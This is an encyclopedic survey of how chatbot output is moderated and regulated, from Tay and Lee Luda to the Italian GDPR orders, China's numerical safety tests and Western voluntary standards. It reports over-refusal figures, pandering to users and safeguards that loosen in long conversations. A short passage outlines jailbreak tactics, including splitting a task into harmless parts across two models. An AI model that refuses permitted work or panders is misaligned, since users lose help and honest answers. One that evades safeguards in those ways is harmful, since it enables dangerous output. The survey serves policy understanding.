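# Content safety regulation and standards for AI chatbots after public failures

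## How chatbots produce harmful content and how providers try to stop it

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text to predict what comes next. Content safety regulation covers the laws, court rulings and technical standards that govern what chatbots may produce, what their makers must do to prevent harm, and who pays when harm occurs anyway. In 2021 South Korea penalised a chatbot's maker for misusing personal data, and in 2023 Italy issued orders against chatbots over risks to their users. Much of the law since then has followed public failures.

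One of the best-known failures predates all of that law. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American, on Twitter. Within 16 hours, Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Microsoft took Tay offline and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. A week later, the company accidentally put Tay back online during testing and had to withdraw it again.

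Three separate things had gone wrong. Part of the trouble was what Tay had learned: Microsoft had trained it on public data and, as Fortune (2016) reported at the launch, expected it to get smarter the more people talked to it, so hostile users were also supplying it with material. Then there was what users asked for. Many of the worst tweets came from a "repeat after me" function that simply echoed whatever a stranger typed. Finally, there was what Microsoft had instructed. Tay gave safe, canned answers about some sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police, but evidently had none ready for the Holocaust. (Instructions can also cause a failure outright, as they did, by xAI's own account, when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025.)

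These causes matter legally because they trace back to different people. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, does the training. Standing instructions come from the provider or from a deployer, a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The request comes from the user. Microsoft's complaint about an organised attack was fair but incomplete, because Microsoft itself had put a bot that echoes strangers on a public network.

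### Who gets hurt

Sometimes the victim is the user, such as a person in crisis who gets encouragement to harm himself or someone with an eating disorder who gets a starvation diet. Sometimes it is an identifiable third person, such as a pupil whose classmates generate a fake nude picture of her. Other output hurts a group, as Tay's did, or the public at large, as instructions for a weapon might. Providers use other categories. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), which describes the company's defences for its Claude models, lists physical, psychological, economic and societal harm and harm to individual autonomy. For legal purposes the victim matters more, because who was harmed determines who could sue and what they had agreed to. A user has at least clicked through some terms of service, unlike the pupil in the fake picture.

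Some harmful output is itself illegal. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime almost everywhere, and a growing number of countries punish non-consensual intimate images, which are sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. Laws also differ between countries that the same model may serve. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but lawful in the United States. Much of the output that hurts users is lawful, however. No general rule forbids telling an adult how few calories a person can live on. To address this lawful but harmful output, regulators have to look at how a company builds and runs the product.

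### The points of control

Output moderation means any measure that stops, changes or removes what a chatbot generates. Providers apply these measures in layers, and the earliest take effect long before a user types anything.

A developer can start by removing material from the training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists typical automated filters, which took out sexual content and sensitive personal details. Filtering works well against knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a stand-in for dangerous expertise, and their largest filtered models did about as well at medicine as ordinary models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering works less well against hatred and recklessness, because they aren't facts that a model can fail to learn. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that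 filtering gave lasting protection against knowledge useful for biological weapons but not against toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. It also cites two other teams whose models, trained without toxic text, were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. This may be because a model that has seen little abuse is worse at recognising it.

The next layer is safety training, in which people rate the model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. This layer handles most bad requests without extra machinery, but the model also learns the raters' weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that models trained this way sometimes pander to the user, which is a serious flaw when the user is asking for agreement with a delusion. It also cites findings that chatbots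 behave worse in languages that were scarce in their training data.

Safeguards can also fail in long conversations. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has acknowledged that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The chatbot may point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen for difficulty. Reviewers for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the September 2026 model Claude Fable 5.1, still saw the model sometimes loosen a limit it had already set.

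The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The one in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) runs to several pages. It bars romantic or sexual content involving minors and tells the model not to give calorie targets to a person who shows signs of disordered eating. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with harmful requests in seven languages. The share of answers that gave no help with the harm rose from 94.67% without a system prompt to 99.53% with the one on the claude.ai website, while refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. These figures come from test prompts under deliberately strict grading and are a poor guide to the rates in daily use. The safeguard is also limited because the system prompt is part of the product, not the model, so a deployer who builds an app on the bare model may write a different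 one or use none.

Classifiers are separate models that label a prompt or an output as allowed or not. Anthropic runs several at once, each for one kind of harm. When one detects a violation, Anthropic can add corrective instructions to the system prompt or stop the reply. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, reports that Anthropic tested a pair of classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs, against 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). The attacks' success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing rose by 23.7%. Anthropic later cut the extra computing to roughly 1%.

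Some classifiers also return a reason and a confidence level. With *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an application can automatically block content flagged with high confidence and send uncertain cases to a larger classifier or a person. To detect known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), providers compare a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with a database. This finds copies of known images but not newly generated ones.

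Classifiers tend to miss harm that isn't contained in any single message. OpenAI says recognizing risk that only becomes clear over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, and its work on the problem has so far covered self-harm and harm to others.

A provider can also act against a user's account after the model has answered. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* reports that OpenAI warns users who seek CSAM, may suspend them temporarily, and permanently removes them for repeated violations. A ban stops a persistent offender at least until they open another account, but it cannot take back an answer the model has already given, and it does not affect people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

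The last layer is human review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read flagged conversations in context, pass serious cases to investigators, and notify the police when they see an imminent and credible risk to others. Reviewers can often tell whether someone is writing a crime novel or planning a crime. But people can't check every reply before it is sent in a service with millions of users, and reviewers who work from an automated assessment tend to trust it too much. Experts also disagree at times. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, the clinicians reached the same conclusion only 71 to 77% of the time.

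### Getting around the controls

Users who want forbidden output disguise the request, write it in a language the model handles poorly, present it as fiction or scholarship, or split it into harmless-looking parts. Developers collect successful attacks and train models to resist them, and attackers look for new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one public exercise that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, though it adds that many current models resist most of the older techniques.

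Splitting a harmful task into harmless pieces is the hardest method to stop. Outside testers hired by Anthropic made about 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working software attacks. They found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete attack from that model alone. In four sessions, however, they got a complete attack by asking Fable 5.1 for separate harmless components and having a weaker model do the dangerous part. Anthropic's policy allowed each request to Fable 5.1 in those sessions, so a classifier that passed them was applying the policy correctly.

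### False alarms

Rare harms are hard to detect even without attackers, because false alarms can outnumber real cases. If 1 in 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations is harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 950 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
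| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Of the 10,940 flags, 950 are correct, or 8.7%. More than nine in ten are false because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones so heavily that flagging even 1% of the harmless ones produces 9,990 mistaken flags. At three minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 547 hours.

The assumed numbers are plausible. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is half the rate in the example. At that rate, about 4.5% of the messages the same classifier flagged would be correctly flagged. The company compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

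Better classifiers greatly reduce false alarms. *Exstill* reports that Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. At that rate, instead of 1%, false alarms would drop to about 500, and roughly two flags in three would be right. However, that system deals mainly with weapons, where harmful content is easier to distinguish from harmless content than it is with despair or flirtation. Another remedy is to check every flag with a second classifier. If both classifiers had the original error rates, false alarms would drop to about 100, but missed cases would nearly double, from 50 to about 98. These estimates assume that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but they would probably misjudge many of the same cases.

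Users often experience false alarms as over-refusal, when a chatbot rejects a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the typical example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Refusing more harmless requests doesn't reliably make a model safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available models, mostly older ones, and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures. Over-refusal also affects some users more than others. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that he was proud to be Jewish, apparently because it treated the word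 "Jewish" as a risk.

Newer models can be just as quick to refuse harmless requests when the provider chooses to be cautious. Anthropic set conservative safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35% of the long professional tasks in one test.

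"Reliable" is therefore a risky word to use in a statute. The classifier in the example catches 95% of harmful conversations but still misses 50 in every million conversations, and a lawyer for the family in one of those 50 would dispute that it is reliable. A provider can reduce the misses by flagging more conversations, but it can guarantee zero only by not answering anyone. A legislature that wants a rule companies can follow has to specify which error it means and how to measure it, or require reasonable precautions instead of a result. It should also consider what happens after a conversation is flagged, because showing a helpline number to 9,990 people who didn't need it does little harm, while reporting them to the police would be a scandal.

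### Four legal ideas

When prevention fails, courts and legislatures mostly apply legal concepts that are much older than chatbots. One is the duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. Courts developed it case by case, and some legislatures have since written similar duties into statutes for online services. A regulator can enforce these statutory duties before anyone sues.

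Negligence is the usual ground for suing someone whose carelessness caused an injury. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, and caused the injury as a result.

Product liability law holds manufacturers responsible for injuries caused by their defective products, often even if they took all reasonable care. Whether it applies to a chatbot depends on whether the court considers software, or the words it produces, to be a product.

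Intermediary immunity protects services that carry other people's content, such as a social network that hosts users' posts. The best-known example is Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act. This immunity fits chatbots awkwardly because the user supplies only the request and the provider's system writes the answer.

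## The first binding rules in South Korea, Italy and China, from 2021

The first regulators to act against chatbot makers used data protection law, which governs how organisations collect and use information about identifiable people. It was not written with chatbots in mind, but it was already in force, and a public authority could enforce it without waiting for a lawsuit. It was also relevant to every chatbot maker, because they all handle personal data in their training material or in conversations.

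### Lee Luda

Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It drew more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month. In early January 2021 people complained that it was making racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and the press reported the story. On 12 January the country's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an inquiry into the maker, ScatterLab.

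On 28 April the commission fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. It also issued corrective orders, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* reports the commission's finding that ScatterLab had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of KakaoTalk, a popular messaging app. ScatterLab had collected the messages through two of its other apps and had not deleted or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. Its terms of use mentioned "new service development", but the commission held that users could not have guessed from this phrase that their private chats would be used for a chatbot.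 ScatterLab had also posted 1,431 of the messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, with 22 people's first names still in them.

None of the eight violations concerned the remarks that had started the inquiry, even though those remarks were themselves personal data, unlike a modern chatbot's. Lee Luda replied by picking a message from ScatterLab's database of 100 million, all written by women in their twenties. The commission could therefore object that ScatterLab had reused a woman's private message without her consent, but not that the message was homophobic. If all 600,000 users had agreed to the reuse, most of the case would have disappeared, but the remarks would have been just as hateful. The fine came to about 15 US cents per user.

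### The Italian orders against Replika and ChatGPT

Replika is a companion chatbot, built to keep up a personal relationship with its user, who can set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker, the San Francisco company Luka, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante had followed up press reports and found that Replika had no age check and gave replies unsuitable for children.

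An order of this kind shuts a chatbot down, because it can't reply without processing what the user types. Luka blocked Italian users at once. In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if Luka met six conditions. Most dealt with the privacy policy, users' rights over their data and age checks. The closest the Garante came to regulating output was a condition requiring a plan to let users flag inappropriate replies so that Replika would not repeat them.

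The Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), found three groups of violations of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Luka had not stated its legal ground for each use of people's data. Its privacy policy was incomplete, misleading in places and available only in English. Luka also had no way of keeping children out. The Garante's May 2025 press release, *AI*, puts the fine at €5 million and announces a new investigation into how Luka trains its model. Luka has challenged the decision in court.

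The Garante addressed Replika's harmful replies indirectly, through data protection law. Under the GDPR, a company may process only the data it needs for its purpose. Luka said that its service was for adults, so it did not need any data about children and should have taken measures to avoid collecting them. The Garante considered what Replika might say to a child only as a reason for treating the missing age check as serious, and it used foreign press reports of self-harm linked to the chatbot for the same purpose. If Luka had checked ages flawlessly and provided an excellent privacy policy in Italian, none of the violations in the decision would have covered Replika encouraging an adult in crisis to harm himself.

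Even the age check was weak. By April 2025 Luka asked for a date of birth and made rejected users wait 24 hours before trying again, but a child could avoid the wait by using a private browser window and a different email address. A child who had lied about their age to register could later enter their true date of birth in the profile and keep the account. Users could also flag replies by then, but the Garante could not determine what happened next. Its final orders dealt only with the privacy policy and the age check.

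Luka still changed the output, without any finding that the law required it to. In March 2023 it told the Garante that it had closed sexual conversations to new users, and it later offered to remove them entirely in Italy. Because its product was offline, Luka had good reason to offer more than the statute required.

The ChatGPT case followed the same course until a court intervened. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), it began with press reports of a technical fault on 20 March 2023. On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and on 11 April it suspended the ban, subject to conditions that included a public information campaign. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the ban worked because within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users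 keep their data out of training and introduced an age check.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, again without citing harmful answers. It objected that OpenAI had trained its models without first establishing a legal basis, explained its use of data badly, launched without an age check, failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach and failed to run the information campaign properly. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and on the internet.

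OpenAI challenged the fine in court, and the court suspended it in March 2025 in exchange for a guarantee of the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the decision because the Garante had lacked the authority to make it. Under the GDPR, the authority in the member state where a company has its EU base leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had opened its penalty proceedings.

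The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court disagreed. It relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national authorities, that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless an authority has already made a final decision. Luka had tried a similar defence in the Replika case, citing an establishment in the Netherlands, but it never even gave the Garante the Dutch company's name.

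The Rome judges did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the same allegations. National authorities can still impose urgent provisional measures, so a quick ban like that of March 2023 remains possible in principle. But the judgment annulled the only final GDPR decision by any European authority on the launch of ChatGPT.

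Data protection law applies directly to chatbot output about identifiable people. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person is arguably processing inaccurate data about that person. Lukasz Olejnik, a Polish security researcher, complained about made-up details of his biography, and the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint about accuracy in April 2024. Such complaints cannot address harmful output that isn't about an identifiable person, such as a starvation diet or a racist joke.

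### China's Interim Measures

China regulated AI output directly. Its rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and those for synthetic content, including generated text, in January 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI law by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026). The Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a laboratory that only tests a model in-house.

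Article 4 bars services from generating, among other things, content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the nation's image or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, as well as "false and harmful" information. It also requires providers to take steps against discrimination.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so a company cannot claim immunity as an intermediary for its chatbot's answers. Whether it can do so under American law is an open question. China's general internet rules also forbid producers to publish 11 types of illegal information and require them to guard against nine types of "unhealthy" information that is legal. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that supports the Interim Measures, anyone who offers a generative service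 through a chat window or a programming interface is a provider. This includes a firm that builds an app on another company's model, and the firm must choose a model already filed with the authorities.

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating it, stop transmitting it and remove it. The provider must then correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report to the authorities. A draft from April 2023 allowed three months for retraining, but the final text sets no deadline. This is probably wise, since safety training on one kind of request can upset a model's behaviour on others and nobody can promise how long a repair will take. The duty begins when the provider discovers the content, so the article doesn't require a guarantee that no illegal answer will ever appear. But it sets no threshold of seriousness, so on its face a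 single illegal answer triggers all of these steps.

The same article requires a provider that finds someone using the service for illegal activities to warn them, restrict their functions, or suspend or end their access, and to keep records and report the matter. TC260 turned this into a rule of thumb that providers should act against a user who enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. Such a rule can penalize heavy users for a filter's mistakes. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, a person who sends 200 harmless messages a day will get five or more flags about one day in twenty. The document's 2025 successor lets each provider choose the number, as long as it announces the rule to users.

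Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. Article 21 relies mostly on penalties in older laws. Where those laws contain no applicable penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order corrections, and in serious cases suspend the service. Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges, including against the makers of the companion app Alien Chat.

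### A test with numbers

In China, a provider preparing to file has to show that its model meets numerical safety thresholds. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first version of these thresholds in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced that version as the main reference in November 2025. The new standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), keeps nearly all the thresholds.

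Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and largely repeat Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity or occupation. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property. Seven are harms to other people, including danger to physical or mental health, unauthorised use of a likeness, defamation and breach of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information or psychological counselling.

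The provider writes three banks of questions, updates them at least once a month, and tests the model on random samples from each.

| What the test measures | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

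A provider must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. A manual check of at least 4,000 items from the filtered data must find at least 96% of them clean, and a larger automated check must find at least 98% clean. The provider keeps a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it every week.

A 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but the test questions target the 31 risks, so ordinary conversations should go wrong much less often. The pass mark also applies to the model's output before classifiers and keyword filters are applied, and these may catch many of the bad answers.

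Luck can decide whether a model near the 90% pass mark passes. A model that would answer 89% of all possible test questions acceptably ought to fail. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, it will get 890 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 9.9. The 900 it needs to pass is about one standard deviation above that average, so it will pass about one time in six. A model with a true rate of 91%, which ought to pass, will fail about one time in eight.

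The full procedure is stricter than a single sample because, under the 2025 standard, people grade one sample of 1,000, software grades another, and the model has to pass both. If the samples were independent and the grading perfect, the 89% model would pass about once in 35 attempts. TC260 had asked for three samples, which would cut its chances to about one in 200. But keyword grading is far from perfect, and may count a harmful answer as a success if it contains no forbidden word. TC260 also lets providers test their own models and doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a company that repeated the test and reported its best result would do better than these odds suggest. A bigger sample would be a simple remedy, since with 10,000 questions the 89% model would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts.

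Each refusal test uses only 300 questions, so the results are rough. A model that wrongly refuses 6% of harmless questions will still pass more than one time in four, even though the limit is 5%.

The weighting is a bigger problem than sampling error. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions in the main bank, while each of the others needs only 20. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions keeps to these minimums for five of the risks to other people (health, likeness, reputation, privacy and personal information). A model could give a bad answer to every question on all five and still score 95%, if it got everything else right. These risks are behind many of the failures that have driven regulation elsewhere, including encouragement of self-harm and fake nude pictures. The refusal test doesn't fix this, because its questions need to cover only the first two groups.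 A model can therefore pass without having learned to refuse any questions about self-harm, although a provider can add more of them and a careful one would.

### Censorship and measurement

The most obvious objection to the Chinese test is that it enforces political censorship. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated both documents, notes that some of the risks in the TC260 document, such as algorithmic bias and disclosure of personal information, are widely recognised internationally. It says the guidance on questions about China's political system and history reflects the country's tight internet censorship.

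The scoring rules make censorship a condition of passing. A model that discussed subversion, national security and separatism freely might fail only 150 of the 2,000 questions on the main test and pass with 92.5%. But it would fail the refusal test, because those three topics supply at least 60 of the 500 questions in the bank and a model may miss only 5% of the questions it is asked. A company that declines to censor can't compensate by doing especially well on other topics, such as protecting children.

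The cap on over-refusal partly protects users, but most of the topics that the bank of answerable questions must cover are about China: its system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. A model that refused all questions about Chinese politics would fail. It has to discuss the country's history, and under the main test its answers must not harm the national image. For a user who wants an honest answer, this may be worse than a refusal, which makes it obvious that something is missing.

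The case for a measurable standard doesn't depend on which risks it lists. A provider in China knows before launch what its model has to achieve. In most legal systems, the test is instead whether the company took reasonable care, and a judge may not decide that until years later, after somebody has died. The Chinese standard also limits both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, so a provider cannot get a good safety score with a chatbot that refuses everything. Under the rules of TC260, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign an in-house assessment, which makes them answerable for the result. Another country could keep these testing and sign-off requirements and replace the political items with risks of its own choosing.

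It would have to change more than the list, though. A provider that writes its own test questions and then trains on similar ones may produce a model that is good only at the test. An independent body could keep the questions secret, as the industry group MLCommons does with part of its voluntary AILuminate benchmark. Failure would also need a clear consequence. TC260 rates a provider that misses some requirements "partially met" overall and lets it explain how it plans to meet them, which leaves the decision to the discretion of the officials who handle the filing.

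Enforcement is uncertain in China too. In its note on the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, the Center doubts that the stricter provisions can be enforced in such a fiercely competitive industry. One provision requires consent from everyone whose personal information is in the training data, which a developer could hardly obtain for a model trained on much of the web. The content thresholds are more realistic, because Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek helped draft the standard and are unlikely to have agreed to a pass mark they expected to miss.

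### Labels and companion chatbots

Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the service. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and mark posts that have it as AI-generated. If they find no hidden label but detect other traces of AI, they must mark the post as suspected AI-generated content. A user may ask the provider for a copy without the visible label but must then label it themselves, and the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

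Labels can counter deception, for example by warning viewers that a politician never gave the speech in a video, and the metadata may help the police trace a file. But labels do little for a pupil shown in a fake nude picture, who suffers even when all her classmates know it is fake.

Labels and banks of single questions cannot detect a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* notes that the earlier regulations gave only limited guidance on chatbots that imitate people. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for them, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), and invited comments until 25 January. The draft covered any product that simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people through text, pictures, sound or video.

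The regulator and four other government departments issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that provide sustained emotional interaction, according to *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026). The word "sustained" makes their scope much narrower than the draft's. The draft would presumably have covered a shopping assistant that sympathises once about a late parcel. The final rules do not, though they clearly cover an app like Replika.

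The rules do restrict what companion services can say to minors. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that the services may not generate content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits. The Garante had to treat such replies as a symptom of a missing age check, whereas a Chinese regulator can now object to the reply itself. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes the measures as the first to treat the way a humanlike manner can lead people on as the central risk. This is harder to measure than a forbidden sentence because "extreme emotional responses" depend on the reader, and the same goodbye from a chatbot may leave one teenager indifferent and another desperate.

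Providers must assess a companion service for safety and report to the provincial cyberspace authority before launch. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, they must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Lee Luda had 750,000 users less than a month after its release, so it would almost certainly have crossed the monthly threshold by then.

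## Voluntary standards and safety benchmarks, from 2023

Outside China, most laws that apply to chatbots require "reasonable" care or "adequate" safeguards and leave companies to work out what that means. A standard can set out a process for managing risk or a test to pass. It can also serve as evidence of what careful companies normally do, which judges often compare with a defendant's conduct in negligence cases. But common practice isn't decisive. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry hadn't fitted them either. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Following a recognised standard therefore gives a chatbot provider a good argument that it took reasonable care, but a court could still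 find it negligent.

### Standards for managing risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as AI 600-1, as a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI. It accompanies the general AI framework that NIST issued in January 2023. Two of the guide's 12 risk categories cover most of the well-known chatbot failures. "Dangerous, violent, or hateful content" includes threats, radicalising material and recommendations to self-harm. "Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" includes synthetic CSAM and non-consensual intimate images of adults. A third category includes users' emotional entanglement with a system.

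The guide suggests about 200 actions, including filtering out CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, setting minimum performance thresholds for launch, and reviewing the company's own response after an incident. It doesn't specify the thresholds, so two companies could both claim to have followed the advice even if one tolerated a hateful answer in every 50 and the other in every 50,000.

The guide can still have legal force. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with AI 600-1 or a similar framework.

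Federal support for the guide has weakened. The agency wrote it under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The guide was only advice, so the revocation didn't release anyone from a duty. In July 2025 Trump used his AI Action Plan to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework underlying the guide. Those instructions most directly affect the guide's categories for information integrity, bias and environmental impact, not self-harm or fake nudes. The agency's AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents the first benchmark from the center's collaboration with the company Scale AI, which tests whether models help with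 dangerous chemistry.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, goes further because an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. The company needs an AI policy, named people responsible for it, regular assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits, and a way to correct problems. The auditor checks that this system exists and that staff use it, but the standard doesn't require anyone to test the chatbot with thousands of hostile questions. A company could record that its companion app answers 2% of users in crisis badly, accept the risk, schedule another review, and still have its paperwork in order.

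MLCommons (2026) similarly criticizes the standard for setting requirements for procedures and governance without specifying how to measure whether a model's risks are acceptable. The criticism is right, though MLCommons had an interest in making it because it was announcing its own testing service and risk label at the time. Certification is still useful after a failure because the records should show which risks the company knew about and who accepted them, although this may help a claimant's lawyer more than the company.

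### The European code and the missing standards

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary but tied to a binding law, the AI Act. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that 13 independent experts drew it up. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is for providers of the most advanced ones. The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

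OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU code of practice, but Meta declined. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Providers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hateful output isn't on the list, largely because a systemic risk under the AI Act must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Chatbots can produce hateful output without such capabilities, as Tay did in 2016. An appendix mentions hateful content, CSAM and non-consensual intimate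 images as examples of other risks to consider, but the provider makes the first judgement about whether they are systemic for its model.

xAI announced on 31 July 2025, about three weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, that it would sign the safety chapter. The European Commission lists it as a signatory to that chapter alone, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The company had agreed to follow the code on safety, but the code did not require it to treat the failure that had just put it in the news as a systemic risk.

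Harmonised standards would carry more legal weight than the code. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver a set by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft standard, on quality management, reached public consultation in October 2025. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. The standards would do little about the output of ordinary chatbots, because they deal with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and a general-purpose chatbot isn't normally classed as high-risk.

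### How AILuminate works

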